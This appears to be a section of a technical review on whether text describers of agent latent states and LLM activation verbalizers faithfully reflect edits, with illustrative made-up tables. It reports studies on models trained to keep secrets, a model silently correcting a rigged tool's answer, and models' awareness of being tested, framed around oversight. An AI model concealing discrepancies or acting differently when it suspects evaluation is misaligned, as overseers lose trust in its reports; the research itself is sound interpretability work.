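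Suppose an edit makes the key agent 95% confident that the key is in the right room, when it is actually in the left. The key doesn't move, so the prediction step changes nothing. If the doors are closed, the image is equally likely whichever room holds the key, and the confidence stays at 95%. If the doors are open, the camera shows the key in the left room. If this image is 99 times as likely when the key is there, the odds in favor of the right room drop from 19:1 to 19:99, and the confidence falls to 16% after one image. A second, independent image that is equally strong evidence would lower it to 0.2%. An image without a key can also lower the confidence, for example if the agent looks through the open right-hand door and sees an empty room.

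The models in these studies have a structure similar to an ideal observer's, though a trained world model isn't one. In Dreamer, images that show the key on the left keep feeding "left" into $h$, whereas images of closed doors provide nothing to replace the edited value. Chen and Liu's model explicitly switches the source of one part of its state, which comes from a network that receives the new observation when the object is visible and from a prediction when it is hidden.

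Some evidence suggests that inserted memories can influence an agent for a long time, although it comes from an agent without a world model. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) measured how long an agent's recurrent memory takes to settle during a task. It reports that settling most often took about 250 steps in ordinary episodes and about 50 when the agent started with a memory that had already settled. Randomizing certain dimensions of that memory raised the figure back to about 250. The inserted memory seems to have supplied information that the agent would otherwise have had to gather by exploring.

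RolloutFaith also differs from the key agent's test in that its reference patch moved the model's predictions closer to the truth. A new image would therefore have been consistent with the patch, and would have helped bring the unedited copy's predictions closer to the patched copy's. The key agent's edit inserts something false, so any image that shows the key will contradict it.

Waiting a few steps could sometimes make a broad edit more precise. If a swap of all of $h$ has also copied the agent's position from the source run, the next few images show where the agent actually is, so they might correct the position stored in $h$ while leaving the remembered room in place. But images that contradict the memory of the key could also damage it, so the experimenter would need to check both the position and the remembered room after the wait.

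Barker and Leonetti's translator describes a plan from a rollout, which contains no new images. If an edit changes a visible fact, the translated plan may therefore contain the false version for all 16 steps, while the live agent corrects it after one or two. The experimenter should compare the plan's text with the rollout's actions before comparing it with the live agent's.

### When to read the text and the action

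The fairest comparison gives the describer and the policy the same latent state at the same step. For the key agent, a good step is again the one just before the paths to the two doors separate. The agent's next action will show which door it has chosen, but it has not yet made a turn that would reveal the choice to the describer.

The experimenter can therefore keep this decision step fixed and vary when the edit happens, for example 0, 5, 10 or 20 steps before it. Forcing the same actions in the edited, base and source runs until the decision step keeps the agent's position the same in all three. The experimenter reads the text immediately after the edit, then reads both the text and the action probabilities at the decision step. The made-up results below show how far each reading moved from the base run towards the source run.

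| Steps from edit to decision | Text right after the edit | Text at the decision | Action at the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| 10 | 80% | 45% | 44% |
| 20 | 80% | 20% | 18% |

When an experimenter edits the agent 20 steps before the decision, the edit's effects on the text and the action fade together. At the decision step, the gap between the two is only 2 percentage points. Comparing the first text with the later action would give a gap of 62 points, which the experimenter might wrongly blame on the describer. The experimenter still has to compare the text and action from the decision step for each swap.

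The result would be very different if, in the last row, the text at the decision had stayed at 72% while the action fell to 18%. The key would then have affected the describer for longer than it affected the policy. The descriptions would look consistent with the agent's behavior right after the edit but become misleading later, so a single early measurement would miss the problem.

Repeating the edit at every step would keep it from fading, but it would also override the agent's own updates. Repeated edits could show whether the policy responds to the information at all, but not how the agent behaves after a single change to its memory.

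One more reading is useful if the agent goes through the right door. The agent now sees an empty room, so the false memory should lose its influence on both the description and the behavior. If the agent turns back towards the left door but the description still places the key on the right, the description no longer matches the behavior after the agent has corrected the edit.

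## What happened when describers of language-model activations were tested?

Researchers have tested describers far more often on language models than on world-model agents. The language-model papers call the describer a verbalizer. It describes an activation, the vector that the model computes for one token (a word or part of a word) at one layer. In some experiments, researchers change the activation and read the resulting description. In others, they change the description, turn it back into an activation and observe what the model does.

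These results may not carry over to Dreamer. A language model's activations help it predict words, and its verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the same model, so the verbalizer already has much of what it needs to describe them. Dreamer's ordinary training doesn't connect $h$ with words, so its describer has to learn that connection from captions. The failures are probably a better guide than the successes, because if a verbalizer with this advantage ignores part of an activation, a describer without it could easily do the same.

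### Two ways to train a verbalizer

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h_o$ at each placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h_o' = h_o + \lVert h_o \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

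The oracle then learns to predict the words of a known answer $y$ to the question $q$:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, q,\, v)$$

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions that the described model had received before a conversation, such as which tone to adopt. Others were yes/no questions about a text, or questions about which words came just before or after the activations.

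Three of the four main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. For the fourth test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give bad advice, such as risky financial tips, and the task was to identify what this training had changed. On all four tests, the best oracles matched or beat the earlier methods that looked inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low.

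A natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The verbalizer, AV, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor, AR, turns that text back into an activation. Training minimizes the distance between the original and the reconstruction:

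$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)} \left[ \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 \right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions. Reconstruction quality is usually measured as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from guessing the average, so an edit to the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses could leave the text unchanged.

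This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries, then added a penalty for drifting away from that style. They also checked whether the two models had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

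The texts were useful in audits of new models. In one case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this.

The texts also contained many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes were correct more often than specific claims, and claims repeated at neighboring tokens were correct more often than those that appeared once. For the key agent, a describer with this weakness might reliably mention a key and two rooms but name the wrong room.

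### Editing the text and watching the behavior

The reconstructor makes it possible to run the edit test in reverse. The experimenter changes a word in the description, turns both versions into activations, and adds the difference between them to the model's own activation:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the added vector is half as long as the activation.

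Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, then added the resulting vector at that one token. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

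Unlike steering, replacing the activation with the whole reconstruction of the edited text didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. But the same kind of replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the model's planning. The same text edit can therefore seem to work or fail depending on how the experimenter inserts it. One possible reason is that steering scales the difference between the two texts' reconstructions to a chosen size, while replacement leaves it at its original size.

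In the rhyme experiment, the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector may simply make that word more likely. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because its edit did not mention the answer it produced. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text for the last token of the formula and added the resulting vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's original preference for even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

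Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the text captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker interpretation. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. On this reading, the experiment shows that the edited state affects the choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer.

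The reverse test can also succeed when the verbalizer's text is uninformative. Suppose the key agent's verbalizer writes "the key is in the left room" whatever the latent state contains. If the experimenter changes "left" to "right", a good reconstructor still turns the difference into a vector that sends the agent through the right-hand door. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into effective edits, but the verbalizer could still miss an edit made directly to the latent state.

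### VERS: a text edit that shortens reasoning

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, extended the reverse test by using text edits to change how a model reasons. Language models that reason in writing before they answer often stop to check their work, typically in a new paragraph that begins with "Wait". Vitenko trained an autoencoder on Qwen3-1.7B and applied it at the paragraph breaks just before such checks. The last paragraph of the verbalizer's text predicts what the model will write next. The *continue edit* replaces this prediction with a fixed sentence saying that the solution continues, and the *doubt edit* replaces it with one saying that the model will double-check.

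The first experiment made one edit at one paragraph break, with $\alpha = 0.25$, and counted how often the next paragraph started with an expression of doubt.

| Added at the paragraph break | Doubt where the model had originally continued | Doubt where the model had originally written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |
| Continue edit | 6.5% | 74.2% |
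| Doubt edit | 35.1% | 96.7% |

The edits changed the model's next step in the direction their words described, and a random vector did not. However, the model still expressed doubt in 74.2% of cases after the continue edit. Vitenko chose a small edit strength because at higher strengths even the controls suppressed doubt, so the result would no longer have depended on what the edit meant.

Vitenko then averaged the continue edits from 35 places in a single solution into one direction, and added it at paragraph breaks while the model solved other problems. This time the added vector was as long as the activation. On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. On a large subset of these questions, random vectors of the same length did not shorten the answers. But asking the model to be concise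 also reduced the token count by 34.9%, with almost no change in accuracy. On competition problems, the steered model lost 7 percentage points of accuracy and switched to Chinese in 37% of its attempts.

A direction built in the same way from the doubt edit did not clearly increase doubt at any strength. Reversing the direction from the continue edit nearly doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs at $\alpha = 0.25$. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.022, even though the edited texts had opposite meanings. The doubt edit may have had little to change, because the original texts came from places where the model was about to express doubt anyway. In the key agent, editing "left" to "right" may likewise give a useful vector while editing "right" to "left" does not, so an experimenter should test both.

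VERS did not test whether the verbalizer was needed. Vitenko acknowledges that the reconstructor might give a similar direction from hand-written sentences such as "check the answer" and "continue the solution", without any text about a real activation. Vitenko also did not repeat the edits without the other paragraphs of the verbalizer's text, so how much those paragraphs contributed is unknown.

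Separate evidence suggests that the verbalizer's texts reflected something about the coming step. The word "Wait" appeared in 43.6% of the texts generated just before the model wrote it, compared with 1.7% of those generated before ordinary paragraphs. These runs were unedited, so the result shows accuracy but not whether the text would change to match an edit. One could test that directly by adding the continue vector, running the verbalizer on the changed activation, and checking whether "Wait" disappears from both its text and the model's next paragraph.

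### Does the text follow a changed activation?

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) changed activations by arithmetic. They used word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", and gave the verbalizer the vector

$$v = h(\text{king}) + h(\text{woman}) - h(\text{man})$$

If a description follows the arithmetic "king" − "man" + "woman", it should mention "queen". The test used 30,176 combinations of this kind for each of four language models. With activations taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the target word. The added word in the "king" position appeared in 27% to 34% of descriptions, and the one in the "woman" position in 45% to 78%. The subtracted word almost never appeared, although it is closely related to the others.

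The verbalizer might have reached "queen" by first describing "woman". To check, Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked at texts that mentioned neither of the added words, and the target appeared even more often, in 91% to 95% of them. In analogies where the activation for "woman" alone never led to "queen", the combined vector still did so in 77% to 82% of texts. These controls rule out the simplest shortcuts, but the verbalizer is itself a language model and could have completed the analogy without writing down the intermediate words.

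The result is encouraging for the key agent, because a swap also removes one value and adds another. A good describer should stop mentioning the left room and start mentioning the right one. But only the verbalizer received the combined vector, so there was no behavior to compare with the text. The result also depended on which position in the prompt the activations came from. At one later position, none of the four verbalizers named any of the words.

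How reliably a verbalizer detects an edit also depends on which layer it reads. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and checked whether the verbalizer's text mentioned them. They had trained the verbalizer on layer 24, but it named the concepts more reliably when they gave it activations from layer 12 or 18. By layer 24, the model's computation may have changed how it encoded the concept, much as Chen and Liu's edits moved to new directions at later steps. A version that read many layers was more sensitive to the edits, which Bazzani and Mossing consider unsurprising because its input included the layer they had changed.

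One experiment in the original autoencoder paper recorded both a description and the model's behavior after the same edit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built vectors from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. They added or subtracted these vectors at every layer while Claude Opus 4.6 took several safety and ability tests. They ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness of the test if any of the 50 descriptions indicated it.

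Adding the vectors raised the share of aware responses in all six tests, and subtracting them lowered it. In three other tests, Opus 4.6 had sometimes written that it suspected it was being tested. Subtracting the vectors there reduced mentions of this suspicion by both the verbalizer and Opus 4.6, and stronger edits reduced both further. This resembles the outcome in which the key agent's description and path change together.

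It's still weaker than the key agent's test. The edit was present at the layer the verbalizer reads, so some change in the text was to be expected. The vectors also acted throughout the response, which could change the model's words and therefore the context the verbalizer was describing. Finally, the researchers compared overall rates. Like the equal success rates of the two invented describers, these don't show whether the text and the model's behavior changed in the same responses.

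Šekrst and Geld also question what the edited state represents. A state that encodes an artificial prompt or the format of a known test, rather than a belief about being tested, would respond to the same vectors. In a different test, about blackmail, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the verbalizer's texts mentioned that suspicion. The 50 sampled tokens were a small part of a long response, but sampling does not explain all the misses, because even texts for tokens right next to the model's own statement did not mention the suspicion.

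Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, used a method called Concept Lens that starts from candidate phrases, such as "black hole", instead of from the activation. It gives each phrase a vector by having the model process the phrase in a fixed sentence, and ranks the phrases by how closely their vectors match the activation being read. When the researchers replaced one concept's vector with another's inside the model, the model's answers shifted towards those associated with the new concept. This connects the vectors the method uses to the model's behavior, but it doesn't show whether running the full method after the swap would produce the new concept's name.

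Finding the right phrase was harder than recognizing it. On 2,400 prompts about concepts the text described only indirectly, the complete method put the correct phrase in its top ten for 23.1% to 61.9% of prompts, depending on the model and version. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates, the range rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%. So the key agent's latent state might contain "right room" in a readable form even when an open-ended describer fails to produce it. A fixed question with two possible answers would reveal this, but it wouldn't test what the describer produces unprompted.

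### Answers from the describer's own knowledge

A verbalizer has a language model's general knowledge, so it may fill in facts that the activation doesn't hold. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented people. They trained a language model on biographies that gave each person a home country, a favorite food and four other attributes. They then gave the model's activations to a verbalizer that had never seen the biographies and asked it about the attributes.

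In one version, both the people and their attributes were made up, and the verbalizers got every answer wrong. This may partly be because a verbalizer is unlikely to produce a word it has never seen. A second version avoided this problem by using ordinary foods and countries, but shuffled them so that a person's name no longer suggested the right ones. The verbalizer's answers matched the original associations between names and attributes better than the shuffled facts the model had learned.

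The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Li and colleagues reversed the roles and trained the verbalizer, but not the model it described, on the invented people. A verbalizer that reported only what the model's activations contained should have scored zero, but one trained to answer questions about activations scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. It apparently decoded the name from the activation and supplied the rest from its own training.

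A describer for a world-model agent could also repeat what it learned in training instead of reading the latent. Barker and Leonetti's translator might do this with the one Crafter map it trained on. If the key agent always trained with the key in the left room, its describer might still report the left room after an edit towards "right" had changed the agent's course.

Karvonen and colleagues answered the objection with their own version of the shuffled test, in which the prompt contained only a person's name and the oracle had not trained on the biographies. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training set, and it reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The secret-word test also helps answer the objection, because the words never appear in the prompts, so some of the oracles' correct answers must come from the activations.

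These low scores may be partly due to the described models, which answered open questions about the people correctly more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes/no versions of the same questions. Their activations may not have held the facts in a form that any verbalizer could read from a name alone. Together, the two studies suggest that verbalizers can report facts outside their own knowledge, but often answer from that knowledge instead.

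### Repeating what is in the input

The verbalizer might instead recover the model's input from the activation and describe that. Li and colleagues found that some common benchmarks cannot rule this out, because they ask for simple facts about something in the text, such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, a trained verbalizer answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. The same language model also scored 64% when given only the input text and the question. With Ministral 8B, the language model scored 68% from the text and question alone, while the verbalizer scored 61%.

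They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary language model given only the reconstructed text answered about as well as the verbalizer on most of the benchmark's six categories. The activations hold enough of the input to explain the earlier success, though this does not prove that the verbalizers used it this way.

VERS offers more direct evidence. Vitenko used the verbalizer for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to describe activations from larger models, converted with a fitted linear map. At paragraph breaks where the small and large models had read the same words but differed in how likely they were to express doubt, the texts should have differed too, but the correlation between the two differences was only 0.07 to 0.19. Vitenko concludes that the texts mostly describe what the models have read, and only slightly what is specific to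 the larger model. The conversion also loses information, so a verbalizer trained on the larger model might do better.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model's activations contain but that the model can't easily report from the text. They chose the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read the verbalizer's texts than when it read the original document. Copying the document can't explain this gain. The document did contain the information in some form, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the document alone. The verbalizer may have reported an inference that Qwen3-8B makes internally, or made part of the inference itself.

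Another of their tests deals more directly with behavior. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark next to the correct option, then one with the mark next to a wrong option. If it answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the mark and checked whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the verbalizer's text whether the mark had caused the mistake. The judge's accuracy improved early in the verbalizer's training, but further training and changes to the method raised it little.

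Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. If so, better verbalizers would not help. For the key agent, a description might correctly name the key's room without letting an overseer tell whether the agent would have turned the other way had the key been elsewhere. The overseer can find out by editing the room in the latent and observing which way the agent turns.

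Editing the latent state also helps expose descriptions that merely copy the input, because the edit leaves the image and the agent's history unchanged. It helps less if the describer recovers what the agent glimpsed earlier from a trace in the latent state that the edit also changes.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that an autoencoder's text can lead to a good reconstruction and still be wrong about what the activation does in the model, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to work out which activation the text came from. They contrast this with experiments that check an explanation by intervention. Earlier researchers found an internal feature for Texas when Claude Haiku 3.5 named the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The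 model's output could have contradicted the researchers' explanation, whereas the autoencoder's text is scored by a reconstructor that learned alongside the verbalizer that wrote it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared identifying an activation with getting its details right. The reconstructor turned several texts into vectors, and the test picked the text whose vector was closest to the real activation. In the first experiment, the choice was between the correct text and texts for activations from other conversations, and the test picked the correct text in all 320 comparisons. In the second, the choice was between the correct text and a copy with one false claim, and the test picked the correct text only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 35 cases the standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the result is not clearly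 better than chance.

A hidden code between the two models would not explain this. When another language model reworded the texts without changing their meaning, the reconstructions moved only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from a different activation's text. The results come from a single autoencoder, and the verbalizer wrote the "correct" texts, which may have contained other mistakes. The false claims were about the conversation, where anyone can check them, so Denamganaï considers this the easiest case. Claims about the model's internal processing remain untested.

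The key agent's test depends on this kind of detail, because the descriptions before and after a successful edit may differ only in "left" and "right". If that word hardly affects the reconstruction, training does little to make the verbalizer get it right. The verbalizer could describe the building, the two doors and the agent's position well enough to identify the latent state, and still name the wrong room. An experimenter could check for this before editing anything, by giving the reconstructor both versions of the sentence and seeing which reconstruction is closer to the real latent state.

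The reconstruction sometimes preserves the detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from the texts and found that, on average, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the effect was too noisy to judge single claims. Changing a few words can also produce a vector with a specific effect on behavior, as the edit from "reward" to "penalty" showed. A detail probably matters more to the reconstructor when the model encodes it more strongly at that layer and token.

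Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the false details directly. For the last 50 rounds of training, a language-model judge rewarded claims that the input text supported and penalized claims that it contradicted. The verbalizer's claims became substantially more accurate. Most of the other test results hardly changed, except that the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

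This may result from what the judge was checking. An added concept isn't in the input, so a verbalizer that reports it faithfully can appear to have made it up. Scoring descriptions against captions from Barker and Leonetti's narrator would penalize a faithful description of an edited latent state for the same reason.

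## Why can behavior change while the description stays the same, or the reverse?

Suppose an edit from "left" to "right" sends the key agent through the right door, but the description still places the key in the left room. The experimenter took both readings from the same latent state, just before the paths to the doors separate, so the edit can't have faded between them. This mismatch has four likely causes. The describer may not read the part of the latent state that the edit changed, its sentences may be too coarse to show the difference, or it may report what is usually true. The edit may also have disturbed the policy without changing where the agent expects the key to be, in which case the description is correct.

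### A describer that reads a different trace

In a simple example, the latent state has two numbers, each −1 if the key is on the left and +1 if it is on the right. The policy uses only the first number, and the describer uses only the second. If both start at −1, changing the first to +1 makes the agent go right, but the description is still "left".

The experimenter can test for this by making the opposite swap, which copies everything except the edit target from the source run:

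$$s'' = s_{\text{source}} - P\,(s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{base}})$$

In the example, this swap gives (−1, 1), so the agent goes left and the describer outputs "right". If the two swaps produce these opposite results, the policy and the describer rely on different traces. Like any broad swap, this one needs runs that differ only in which room the key is in.

The swaps may not give a clear answer. For example, a describer that adds the two numbers gets 0 after either swap and has no basis for naming a room. The experimenter can then copy smaller pieces of the remaining state, such as only $z$ or only part of $h$, and see which ones change the text. Training a new probe on the edit target is a poor substitute, because the probe may find the key's room there even if the original describer doesn't use that information.

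### Sentences too coarse to show the change

Some describers can't express the difference that the edit made. If the describer writes "the agent is going to fetch the key" whichever room the key is in, an edit can send the agent to the other door without making the sentence wrong. To check for this, the experimenter only needs to compare descriptions of the unedited base and source runs. If they are the same, no swap between the two runs is likely to change the text. If the describer instead reads a different trace from the one edited, its descriptions of the two runs would differ.

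This problem is likely whenever the text is about tasks and the behavior consists of small movements. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, point out that robots choose actions on a much finer time scale than written reasoning covers. One reasoning step can span many short sequences of actions and be only weakly tied to the action needed now. In driving, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, found that 36.9% of ordinary clips carried a written rationale that also appeared with the opposite stopping outcome. (A single exception is enough to put every clip with the same sentence into this share, so a reader would guess wrong less often than 36.9% of the time.)

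An edit to the key agent's latent state might move the remembered key from the front of the left room to the back. The agent then takes a different path, but the description "the key is in the left room" is still true. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the overseer needs to know, which is another reason to write down the questions before making any edits.

The describer may still pick up a detail that its descriptions omit. To test this, the experimenter can supply the beginning of a sentence, "the key is at the", and compare the probabilities of "front" and "back" before and after the edit. If the probabilities shift, the describer reads the detail but leaves it out of its usual sentences.

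### Falling back on what is usual

A describer learns from its training captions which sentences are common, and it may rely on them when the latent state is unclear or unfamiliar. The verbalizers did something similar when they used what they had learned in training to answer questions about invented people. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026) reports this problem in models that describe videos. After fine-tuning on more detailed captions, the models wrote longer and more specific descriptions, but these included actions that the video did not support, especially when the video was unlike the training data. The models inferred a plausible action from the scene and used their knowledge of language to fill in the details.

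Suppose the key was in the left room in 90% of the describer's training runs, so its prior odds are 9:1 for "left". After an edit towards "right", the latent state favors the right room by 4:1. If the describer combines the two by Bayes' rule, its odds for "right" are 4:9, a probability of 31%. With balanced training data, the same edit would have given 80%. An equally strong edit of a "right" run towards "left" gives odds of 36:1 for "left", a probability of 97%.

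The experimenter should make the edit in both directions. If the description almost always changes to match edits towards "left" but rarely changes to match equally strong edits towards "right", the describer is probably defaulting to the more common room. A describer that reads a different trace would miss edits in both directions.

A second check is to use the describer on a run in which the agent never saw the key. The latent state is unedited but contains no information about which room the key is in, so a good description should leave the key's location unspecified. If nine out of ten descriptions place the key in the left room, those answers come from the describer's training data.

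*ActionLens* (2026), which tests whether models can tell what each of two people in a video is doing, includes a control of this kind. Removing the video lowered accuracy by 15.2 to 33.4 percentage points across five models. But familiar sequences of actions could still help models guess, and one model did slightly better without the video on questions about what came before or after. A describer's accuracy should therefore be compared with its accuracy on runs without a glimpse, not only with random guessing.

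### An edit that only disturbs the policy

The agent may also move right because the edit disrupted the policy's computation, while its memory of the key still encodes "left". *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports this problem in an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. The agent took random actions when the researchers edited its hidden state too strongly, and often failed to show the intended behavior when the edit was too weak.

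A third door would help distinguish a successful edit from a random choice. If the edit changes the remembered room to "right", the agent should go right, whereas an agent choosing at random should sometimes pick the middle door.

A disturbance caused by an edit is harder to detect when the agent always behaves as expected. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can happen with a small network that sorts states into two classes, A and B. The researchers added the average difference between the classes to states from class B, and the network then answered "A", as intended. But for one of the two class B states, the only active unit was one that is inactive for every natural state in class A. The edit produced the expected answer through a route that the network doesn't use on natural inputs, which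 the researchers call a hidden pathway.

They also extended the network to include a third class. In one context the edit still produced the intended class, but in another it produced the third class, which that context would not have produced without the edit. Because an edit can work in one context and fail in another, the experimenter should repeat the same edit for the key agent with different wall colors, starting positions and battery levels.

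The distance between the edited state and natural ones poorly predicts whether an edit used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't affect the models' ordinary answers. Switching the pathways off showed which edits had depended on them.

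One task was to continue a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Among edits that produced the intended pronoun, two common distance measures were worse than chance at identifying those that worked through a planted pathway, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Edits that worked for the wrong reason tended to look more natural than the others.

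A test further downstream did better. The researchers reran the edited model, keeping each later unit within its range in natural runs with the same answer. If much of the decision disappeared, the edit had depended on unusual activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. When every unit stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

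The planted pathways were designed to be a hard case. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a task about singular and plural verbs, when the search for an edit had to avoid the directions that normally carry the answer. This suggests that hidden pathways matter most when the experimenter edits the wrong part of the state.

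The same test should be practical for the key agent, because only the policy lies between the latent state and the next action. The experimenter records the range of activity for each hidden unit in the policy during unedited runs where the agent goes right, then repeats the edit while keeping each unit within its range. If the agent reverts to going left, the edit worked through activity that doesn't normally lead it to the right door. In that case, the text "left room" should not count as a miss.

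### When both beliefs lead to the same action

Now suppose the description changes to "right room" but the agent still goes left. This doesn't count against the description if the agent would have gone left anyway, for example because its battery is low and the charger is on the left.

Okcu and colleagues use a quantity that can help to find such cases, the expected value of perfect state information. If $q$ is a belief about the state of the world and $V(s, a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, it is

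$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[\max_{a} V(s, a)\right] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[V(s, a)\right]$$

$I$ is how much an agent would gain on average by learning the true state before it acts. It is zero if the same action is best in every state that the agent considers possible. To compare situations, the experimenter should use a belief that gives each room a 50% chance. With the agent's own belief, $I$ would be zero whenever the agent is certain, even if the best action depends entirely on which room the key is in.

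The table shows this with invented values. The charger is always on the left, and each cell gives the left door's value, then the right door's.

| Battery | If the key is on the left | If the key is on the right | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10, 4 | 4, 10 | 3 |
| Half full | 9, 3 | 6, 7 | 0.5 |
| Low | 8, 0 | 5, 1 | 0 |

With a low battery, the left door is best wherever the key is, so an edit to the key's room should not change the agent's path. With a half-full battery, the right door is only slightly better if the key is there. An agent that maximizes expected value would choose it only if it were more than 86% sure that the key is on the right. With a full battery, it would need to be more than 50% sure.

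An edit that makes the agent 80% sure the key is in the right room should therefore change its path when the battery is full but not when it is half full. The description "the key is probably in the right room" could be correct in both cases. Someone who didn't separate the two cases would record many false mismatches.

These calculations use values chosen by the experimenter, and the agent may have learned different ones. The agent's own choices are a safer guide:

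1. Pick a situation, meaning a starting position, a battery level and a place for the charger.
2. Run the unedited agent 50 times with the key on the left and 50 times with the key on the right, forcing the same actions between the glimpse and the decision.
3. Keep the situation only if the agent chooses the door to the key in at least 95% of the runs on each side.
4. Make the edits only in the situations that remain.

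The images and actions after the glimpse are the same in both sets of runs, so the difference in the agent's choice must come from its latent state. If a narrow edit then changes the description but not the door the agent chooses, the reason can't be that the policy ignores the key. The selection doesn't use the describer, so it doesn't favor edits that the description happens to reflect. But it leaves out every situation in which the policy ignores the key, so the experimenter should also report how many situations failed the third step.

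### Information that is present but unused

Even if the agent's choice depends on the key in unedited runs, the description may report a trace of the key that the policy doesn't use. Such traces may come from Dreamer's training to reconstruct images. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that training a latent state to predict rewards preserves what planning needs better than training it only to reconstruct observations.

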